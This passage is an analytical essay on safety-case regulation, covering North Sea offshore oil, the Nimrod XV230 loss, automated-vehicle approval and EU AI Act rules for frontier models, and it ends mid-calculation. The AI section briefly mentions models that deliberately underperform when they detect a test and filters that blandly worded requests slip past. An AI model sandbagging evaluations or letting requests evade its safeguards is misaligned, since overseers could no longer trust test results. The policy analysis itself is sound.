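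Major fires are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency on a particular platform. Engineers estimate it from records of pipe failures and from judgement, and a company that does not want to pay for a safety measure can usually find a defensible estimate low enough to avoid it. HSE has since relied less on such calculations and more on whether the company follows good industry practice. This gives companies less room to choose favourable estimates. It also moves the regime some way back towards rules, though engineers can update these rules without waiting for Parliament.

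### How HSE reviews a case

Each case must cover certain subjects, including how the company controls risks, selects and trains key staff, supervises contractors, manages changes such as a shift handover, and responds to an emergency. HSE assigns specialists to read it. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists separate guides for fields such as diving and electrical control systems, along with a template for a first review of the whole case.

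The specialists raise issues with the company, which must answer them. British regulators challenge the assumptions behind a company's disaster scenarios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). If a company claimed that its refuge would withstand a fire for two hours, for example, a fire specialist might ask how much gas the company assumed would be burning. Under HSE's *Framework Diagram*, a procedure revised in 2022, managers who receive a late or inadequate answer consider whether to postpone the decision. When evidence is missing, the company may supply the analysis or explain why the installation doesn't need it. If HSE is still not satisfied, it can withhold acceptance, without which the installation may not operate.

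HSE was more lenient with the first cases. Companies could not finish all the necessary improvements before the 1995 deadline, so HSE accepted many cases on condition that the work continued, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. In some of them, the company still had to complete analysis as well as install equipment. Conditional approval made sense for platforms that were already running, since a strict rule would have shut down much of the North Sea over incomplete cases. But some crews kept working on installations whose risks nobody had fully analysed, and HSE had to make sure that companies did the work they had promised.

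Even so, HSE looked at the arguments before accepting them, whereas ECHA judges a chemical company's arguments only after registration, if at all.

### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry behind the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

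The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew it up with the MOD's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE's engineers surveyed the aircraft zone by zone, listed the hazards and then assessed them. Their list included hazard H73, the risk of fire around the hot-air duct where XV230 later burned, but BAE never assessed it properly. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some, including H73, in both groups. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it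 had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The project team and QinetiQ accepted this. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as tolerable, without any sound basis.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a description of something they already knew. The belief sounds reasonable, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a fleet has flown 400,000 hours without a particular kind of fatal fire. If the true rate is $p$ per hour, the chance of such a record is about $e^{-400{,}000p}$, which stays above 5 per cent until $p$ reaches

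$$p \approx \frac{3}{400{,}000} = 7.5 \text{ per million hours}$$

So the record cannot rule out a loss rate seven times higher than a target of one per million hours. The Nimrod's record also came from a younger fleet with lighter duties.

The people who might have questioned the belief had lost influence or left. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a 1998 airworthiness report that warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force. Officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The MOD then set its logistics organisation a target to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, abolished the RAF's Chief Engineer post and let full airworthiness audits lapse. The project leader told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned".

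### Would a required study have caught it?

A rule requiring only a hazard analysis would have made no difference, because BAE submitted one. A more specific rule might not have helped either. AAPWG, a military working group on ageing aircraft, now advises that an aircraft with some years of service will probably need a hazard analysis of every zone. BAE's survey was much the same, and it found the dangerous zone.

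The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* has a rule against unfinished entries, which looks more promising. The record for each hazard must either recommend further action or document why the remaining risk is acceptable and ALARP. Anyone who applied that rule at the 2004 handover would have seen that the work was incomplete. But the project team could also have complied with it by marking H73 as tolerable, which is roughly what it did.

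The best candidates for a fixed list of required evidence are two studies that the MOD never did. The review criticises it for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks and for not analysing past failures of the hot-air ducts. These studies would have provided longitudinal evidence from the fleet about the two things that had to come together to start the fire. A hot-air duct had already burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. A general rule that the operator of an old aircraft must submit its leak and failure records would have covered both studies without anyone having to foresee the accident. It would have been hard to satisfy that rule with an assurance that the aircraft had always been fine.

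The right study is easy to pick after an accident, and a list written in 2001 might have named others. The review concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. On that view, the people using the method were at fault, rather than the method itself. But a regulator has to plan for companies and officials who lack skill or care, and a short list of compulsory records would have required less of either than a free-form argument did.

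The government chose to strengthen oversight. Ministers accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened in April 2010, according to the MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Ministers rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". Haddon-Cave had hoped the new name would make writers look for danger.

### Confirmation bias

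Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method is at fault. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that confirmation bias leads people who must show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. A reviewer who reads a long, orderly argument may develop the same bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how the system could cause harm. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's complaint that the Nimrod case was a paperwork exercise.

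Her preferred model is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Before the Navy certifies a submarine, it demands verifiable records of measurements and tests for the parts that keep the sea out and let the boat surface, which is close to a required-evidence rule. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began.

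Wilkinson objects that submarines are an unusually easy case for fixed requirements. One organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of boat, whereas offshore companies operate installations ranging from floating production ships to steel platforms that differ from one another even when they look alike. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but his answer is rigorous challenge by a regulator, which he thinks Leveson neglects. He also points out that prescriptive rules rest on a similar assumption, that anyone who follows them will be safe.

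Other specialists disagree about how serious confirmation bias is. Ibrahim Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, call it a credible concern but reject as false some other objections to safety cases, such as the idea that companies write them only after development is over. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. A contributor to a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no sign of it in practice. He said companies he knew submitted the same arguments for the same equipment to regulators that use safety cases and to civil aviation authorities, which don't.

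Nimrod fits Leveson's account of how safety case writers behave, but it is much weaker evidence against Wilkinson's remedy, because nobody tried it. The MOD operated the aircraft, helped to compile the case and signed it off, and no outside regulator had to accept it. Still, challenge works better when the challenger can ask for something the writer did not choose to provide. An HSE specialist with enough experience will know what to ask for, but a list would help a less experienced one.

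### Inspectors and secrecy

Wilkinson's defence therefore depends on having enough good regulators, and Steinzor, an American law professor, attacks it on that point. After BP's Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the United States adopt an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea" (quoted in Hopkins, *Explaining "Safety Case"*). Steinzor thought this a mistake. The American regulator had 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. The Los Angeles Times put the British ratio at about one inspector to three installations, and the United States would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors to match it. Many American facilities were small platforms with no crew, so the real need was lower, but even half that number was politically unattainable.

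British practice did not reassure her either. She cites HSE's own study of the North Sea, which suggested that companies were neglecting the equipment that safety depends on, even though HSE had accepted their safety cases. She also asks why BP, which had long experience of the British system, did not carry its habits to the Gulf of Mexico. BP's safety cases applied only to its British installations, so its conduct in the Gulf is weak evidence about what they achieved in Britain. It does count against the claim that writing safety cases changes a company's whole culture.

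Her other main objection is secrecy. Apart from company officials, their consultants and the regulator, only worker representatives may see a full safety case, and only in limited circumstances. Journalists, insurers and campaign groups cannot check the company's assumptions or whether the regulator challenged them. She would require the best available failsafe technology, publish the compliance documents and impose heavy liability. She also thinks the British risk limits are too lax, but her summary overstates how lax they are. It gives about $1.5 million as the most a company need spend to save a life, omitting the sixfold multiplier she includes in the text.

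Wilkinson's reply to Leveson partly answers the point about capacity. He says British and Australian regulators have had higher status and pay than American ones, which supports Steinzor's view that the method would transfer poorly to the United States. He does not discuss secrecy, which seems the harder objection to answer. Some details of an oil platform should stay confidential for security reasons, but that hardly justifies withholding the whole argument. If outsiders could have read the Nimrod case, someone might have noticed how many hazards were still open.

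### Accident records

Leveson wrote that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, made the opposite comparison. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* quotes him as saying the fatality rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times that of the North Sea, despite the North Sea's harsher conditions.

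Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. The two regions differ in their installations, workforce and training. Britain also changed several things at once after Piper Alpha. Companies moved shutdown valves and bought isolation systems, and a new regulator took over. Death and injury rates mostly reflect falls and other everyday accidents, and Wilkinson notes that these rates do not track the risk of a major explosion.

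The main study is a literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for HSE in 2003. It found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards, and some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits, and managers' opinions of a system they have paid for are a poor measure of whether it prevents explosions.

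Major accidents are too rare to settle the matter. British offshore gas production began in 1967, and there was one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the following 21 years. There has been none in the 31 years since the safety-case deadline of 1995. If safety cases had achieved nothing and the earlier rate had continued, the chance of such a run would still be

$$e^{-31/21} \approx 0.23$$

or almost one in four, and a rate estimated from a single disaster is itself little better than a guess. Leaks of oil and gas are common enough to count, and HSE has recorded them since 1992 because Cullen asked for it. No equally good record exists for the years before, so there is nothing to compare them with.

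## Automated vehicles: a safety case plus prescribed tests

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors and software that takes over the whole task of driving, at least on some roads and in some weather. Regulators usually approve cars through fixed tests with pass marks. Such tests work for brakes, because one stop is much like another, but they work badly for driving, because a test track can't reproduce everything a car meets in a city. A company that knows the tests in advance can also tune its software to pass them. A safety case can cover many more situations, but its author selects the evidence and can miss serious hazards, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

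Regulators have therefore combined prescribed tests with a safety case. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles kept the tests, but lawmakers decided that the complexity of these systems also required documents in which the manufacturer shows that the risks are reasonable. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted a worldwide version that relies more on the safety case and less on fixed tests.

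### The UN regulation

The UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two texts with the same technical content. One is a binding regulation for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as the EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is an optional template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

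The binding regulation is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter estimate of about a month. Approval under the regulation will not automatically allow driverless cars onto public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

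A manufacturer seeking approval must have a safety management system, meaning the procedures by which it finds hazards, checks software changes and deals with faults. Auditors examine this system for the vehicle's whole life cycle. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

The manufacturer must also test the car in three ways. In simulation, engineers can run millions of dangerous situations, but the results are only as accurate as the simulation, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. On a track, they can send a dummy pedestrian in front of a real car, but they can stage only a limited number of scenes. Road trials have real traffic but few emergencies. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, no single method is sufficient,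 and regulators are to assess the evidence as a whole.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events, and each car must store data that investigators can use.

The UN approach requires certain kinds of evidence but lets reviewers weigh their content as a whole. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

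Approval should fail if a required element is missing, because an authority may approve only vehicles that meet the regulation. A manufacturer with excellent road-test results but no safety case would not qualify. If an element is present but weak, the authority can ask for better evidence, run its own confirmatory tests or refuse approval. The manufacturer can also narrow its claim, for example by excluding driving in snow. Unlike the other elements, monitoring has produced no results at the time of approval, so the authority can only check that the manufacturer has a workable plan, then act against the approval later if the reports are alarming or don't arrive.

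The benchmark, a competent and careful driver, is the vaguest part. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it, with no approach presumed better than another. The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. The vagueness matters more because countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak argument to the least demanding authority. Official guidance is supposed to make authorities more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the forum will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after the regulation could take effect.

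The United States has a different weakness, which is that manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly steps in once the cars are on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited opinions on the UN template, and Consumer Reports replied that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In the group's survey, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a compulsory "vision test", requiring a car to show that it can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported it. Such a test could be an inexpensive way to stop very bad systems and would fit easily alongside a safety case, though passing it would prove little about how good a system is.

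### UL 4600 and its list of topics

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard specifies what a company's safety case must address but sets no test mileage, pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

Most of UL 4600 consists of prompts for the safety case's author, on topics such as dirt on sensors, software updates, poor maintenance and pedestrians who behave oddly. The author must address every "mandatory" prompt. A "required" prompt can be left out only if it makes no sense for the vehicle, and a "highly recommended" one only if the author gives a reason. "Recommended" prompts are optional. The "required" and "highly recommended" grades resemble the presumptive requirements in REACH, except that REACH lists studies and UL 4600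 mostly lists topics.

Under UL 4600 a company must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim. If its safety case relies on the car spotting pedestrians 60 metres away at night, the company should count how often cars in service spot them only at a shorter distance. This is a good answer to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because it makes the company say in advance what would prove its argument wrong.

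The prompts mainly help a company avoid forgetting something. The company can still answer one badly, much as the Nimrod team dealt with hazard H73 by marking it tolerable. The standard calls for an independent assessor, but because the standard is voluntary, the company chooses and pays the assessor, and no official has to act on a bad report. Under the UN system, an authority can refuse approval, but it has less detailed written guidance on what to look for, so the standard and UN approval would work well together.

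### 275 million miles without a death

It might seem simpler to demand proof that the cars kill fewer people. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving that would take. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The reasoning is the same as for the Nimrod's 400,000 flying hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, the company must drive so many miles ($n$) that a car with the human death rate per mile ($r$) would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

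$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars are in fact 20 per cent safer than human drivers, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it would require about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years.

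Making the 275-million-mile test a condition of release would also block many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe as a human driver would complete the test without a death only 22 per cent of the time, and a car ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but companies change their software every few weeks, so after 12 years they would have proved the safety of an outdated version.

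The UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver is even harder to test against, because the figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles comes from all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. If a competent and careful driver has half the average death rate, a company needs 550 million miles without a death to show that its car matches that driver.

Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to many deaths, and that releasing cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers would usually save more people over the following decades. Their reasoning about false rejection is sound as far as it goes, but a regulator first has to know that the cars are 10 per cent safer. Demonstrating such a small improvement from deaths alone would take about 50 billion miles of driving, by the method behind the 11-billion-mile figure. A regulator therefore cannot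 sensibly demand long-run evidence about deaths before release. It has to use other evidence at first and collect evidence about deaths after release, while limiting how much harm the cars can do.

### Releasing the cars in stages

Less serious outcomes are more common, so a company can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock gave figures for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
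|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

In a staged release, the regulator allows a small fleet first and lets it grow as the evidence improves. Suppose a company may drive one million miles without anyone at the wheel, but has to stop if its cars are involved in three or more injuries. Over that distance, cars as safe as human drivers would be involved in 0.77 injuries on average and would reach that limit about 4 per cent of the time. Cars ten times as dangerous would average 7.7 injuries and reach it about 98 per cent of the time, with only 0.11 expected deaths. If the regulator had allowed a billion miles at once, the more dangerous cars would have been expected to kill 109 people.

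The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that deaths rise and fall with injuries, which could be wrong for a car that rarely scrapes another vehicle but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian. And a trial with a safety driver measures the car and the human together, so a company cannot assume that a good record will carry over to driverless operation.

California has licensed automated cars in stages since 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. Another state commission licenses paid passenger services. Under the 2018 rules, a company applying to deploy describes its testing and certifies that it is satisfied its cars are safe. In an April 2025 draft, the DMV proposed adding a safety case and minimum test distances, including 50,000 miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars.

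That minimum is far too low to measure injuries. At the human rate, 50,000 miles would produce 0.04 injuries, and even cars that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would complete that distance without a reported crash about 39 per cent of the time. The minimum makes more sense as a check that a company has some experience on the roads it wants to use, and the safety case would have to support the rest of the argument. Since July 2026, state law has also let police report bad driving before it causes a crash, by issuing a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

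Britain is building a similar combination. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, taking published safety principles into account. Those principles must aim for vehicles that drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The government's 2026 *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* says officials will check vehicles against the UN regulation during type approval, and that the check will cover the safety management system, the test methods and the safety case. In 2025 ministers said they would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The pilots should give officials some British evidence before they judge a full application.

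### What Waymo's deployment has measured

Waymo runs the largest American driverless taxi service. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel with those of human drivers. The cars drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from mandatory reports to NHTSA and the human figures from police records in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures for the streets where Waymo operates and for injuries not reported to the police. They counted crashes regardless of fault.

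Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. These crashes were so few that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 39 to 99 per cent, though even a 39 per cent reduction would be a large improvement.

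No laboratory or test track could have supplied this evidence, and it is much better than what the FDA has for flavoured e-cigarettes or HSE has for oil platforms. It is still of very little use for estimating the rate of deaths. With human drivers, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, so one death or none would be consistent with almost any plausible rate. Waymo has since reported well over 100 million miles on its website, which helps, but that report has not had the checks of a journal. A count of deaths can also include crashes that the automated vehicle did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty, stationary Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. Under a rule that required 275 million miles without any fatal crash, Waymo would have had to restart its count.

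The study has other limits. The researchers work for Waymo, although outsiders can inspect the crash reports. The cars were mostly on city streets rather than motorways. The human average includes drunk drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars match the careful driver in the UN regulation. The results also combine several software versions and apply only to Waymo. Another company with similar sensors and a similar safety case could have a much worse record.

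Some dangerous behaviour does not show up in crash counts. In 2025 the Austin school district recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing a stopped school bus about 20 times, including some after the company had tried to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled its software that December. No child had been hurt, so a comparison of injuries would have missed the fault. A prescribed track test with a stopped bus might well have caught it before release. This is a good reason to keep some fixed tests alongside the safety case, and to add to them when monitoring reveals a new problem.

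### Cruise and the missing seconds

Monitoring also depends on companies telling regulators what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

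Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had meant to show the video rather than describe what happened, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting, and that none of those who attended told the DMV about it.

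The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change the software. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted in a criminal case that year that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

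Staged permission worked in one respect, because the DMV could suspend Cruise's permits and did so 11 days after it received the full video. The monitoring worked much less well. Cruise had driven several million driverless miles before one unusual crash revealed the worst fault in its software, and the DMV would have misunderstood that crash if it had not learned about the dragging from someone other than Cruise. It is easier to prevent that kind of misunderstanding than to find faults before they cause a crash. A regulator can set a deadline for companies to hand over the complete recording and sensor data after every serious crash, so that it does not have to rely on a company's summary or a video call. The UN regulation's data-storage requirement makes this possible if national authorities ask for the data.

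Penalties should also be severe enough that companies don't gain by withholding safety information. The fines were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars, and losing the permits hurt it far more. Britain's 2024 Act goes further by making it a crime to withhold safety information about an automated vehicle or to give false information, with heavier penalties if someone is later killed or seriously injured.

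## EU rules for general-purpose AI models

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the developer of a frontier AI model tests the model itself, decides whether the risks are acceptable and puts it on sale. It does not need an authority's approval first, as a carmaker does for a driverless car. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers and can intervene after a model goes on sale. The evidence a developer needs depends on a short legal duty, which binds every developer of a highly capable model, and a much longer Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. The Code requires signatories to arrange independent testing by default.

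### The legal duty and the voluntary Code

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably already passed, according to The Decoder. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (much the same as red-team testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

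A developer that skips adversarial testing therefore breaks the law, however good its other evidence is. But Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, how long it must last or what standard it must meet. The Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate", so a developer that relies on the Act alone can argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

Independent experts wrote the Code to fill in such details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

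Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list, so they must show compliance by other adequate means. The Code's rule on independent testing does not bind them, though the AI Office could still judge them against it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might shape what is expected of frontier developers around the world.

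### From the first tests to release

Suppose the imaginary developer, which has tested its AI assistant's filters only on a fixed list of harmful requests, has signed the Code.

Measure 3.2 requires the developer's evaluations to be "at least state-of-theart", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The measure lists red-teaming only as an example, alongside benchmarks, human uplift studies and simulations. A developer could satisfy the measure without red-teaming, but would still need adversarial tests under Article 55 and a later part of the Code.

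The Code also sets quality standards for studies. Testers must try to draw as much capability out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and they must guard against a model that deliberately does badly when it detects a test. They also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations. The developer must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which lets officials check whether the scores mean what the developer claims.

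Under Appendix 3.3, the more the decision to release a model depends on a particular mitigation, the more thoroughly the developer must test that mitigation, including by trying to defeat it. The imaginary developer has conceded that its model is dangerous without safeguards, so the whole decision depends on them, and its fixed list falls far short of the testing required. If it offered the assistant only to forty vetted laboratories and had staff read every exchange, the decision would depend mainly on the vetting and the staff, and the developer could test the filters less thoroughly.

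This rule is better than a fixed list of tests because the evidence required follows from the safety case. Its weakness is that the developer judges how much each mitigation matters. A developer with four layers of protection can claim that no single layer is critical and test each one lightly, even if the same cleverly worded request would get past both the refusal training and the filters.

The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines risk tiers based on measurable capabilities and explains how it will use them. It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability or safeguards that attackers later defeat. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk or the size of the margin, and the developer may describe a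 risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number. By contrast, British offshore regulators publish a maximum yearly risk of death for a worker.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the AI Office a detailed justification for its decision, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This amounts to a safety case, although the Code does not call it one. The AI Office must normally receive the full report by the time the model goes on sale, but it does not have to read or approve it first. In this respect the Code resembles REACH, under which a company can start selling before ECHA has judged its reasons for leaving out a test.

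A developer may send most of its report up to 15 working days late if it supplies the justification at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Until the rest arrives, officials may have the developer's conclusion without the test results behind it.

Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor a model after release for signs that the risks have become unacceptable. The developer can choose among methods such as paying people who find flaws, searching known malware for traces of the model's use and checking the model's hidden reasoning, but it must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

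For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update its report at least every six months, and sooner if something such as a serious incident undermines the justification. The developer therefore has to keep collecting evidence and revising its case to reflect it.

### The rule on independent evaluators

Appendix 3.5 addresses the gap in the imaginary developer's file by requiring a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the signatory financially and is free from the signatory's control. The requirement does not apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the signatory has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

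A developer that relies on a failed search must have started searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must explain in its report how it met the conditions. A missing test does not automatically block release, but the developer must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Invented numbers show what this could mean. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the risk is 0.3 times the acceptable limit. With a good outside test, it believes the true risk could be up to twice its estimate. Without one, it believes the true risk could be up to five times as high. The upper estimates, as multiples of the limit, are

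$$0.3 \times 2 = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$$

The developer could release the model in the first case but not in the second. The Code does not set the multiplier, so a developer could choose three instead of five, get 0.9, and release the model. The AI Office would have to dispute that choice after the model was on sale.

The search exception does not cover a developer that only wants to avoid delay or keep its model secret. However, the developer writes the call and judges the applicants, so low pay, a short deadline or harsh confidentiality terms could make a search fail. Officials who check such a file should therefore ask what the developer offered, as well as how long the call was open.

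The AI Office has been consulting experts on qualification and independence requirements for evaluators, according to a workshop notice from the European Commission. Clear requirements would reduce the developer's discretion. They could also specify how much paid work an evaluator may do for a developer before the evaluator becomes financially dependent.

A developer can release a model against an outside evaluator's advice, even after a thorough evaluation, if it can justify doing so. It must attach any available reports and explain whether the findings influenced its decision.

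### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

To use this exemption, a developer first needs a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2, this can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. It can also be a later model that has completed the Code's full risk assessment, provided the AI Office has received the report. The developer must know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies if:

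- the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk and must allow a wide margin for uncertainty. The exemption makes sense for a cheaper version of an existing model. The hypothetical developer could hardly use it to avoid outside testing of a new flagship model's biological risks, because the flagship would normally score higher on biology than its predecessor. The developer might still use the exemption for another risk, such as large-scale manipulation, if the relevant scores had not risen.

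If the developer is wrong about the reference model, the error carries over to every model compared with it. Suppose the developer released an assistant in spring 2025 whose filters miss blandly worded requests, and nobody noticed. In 2026 it releases a cheaper version with the same filters. The new model qualifies because it could cause harm in the same way as the old one, scores lower on the benchmarks and has no known new weakness. The benchmarks measure what the model can do, so they would not reveal the fault in the filters.

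The conditions for a reference model would not reliably catch the fault either. A model from before July 2025 may never have been independently tested. For a later model, the AI Office only needs to have received the report and may not have checked it.

Suppose an outside evaluator would miss this fault one time in ten. If five models shared the fault and each had its own independent evaluation, the chance that all five evaluations would miss it is

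$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

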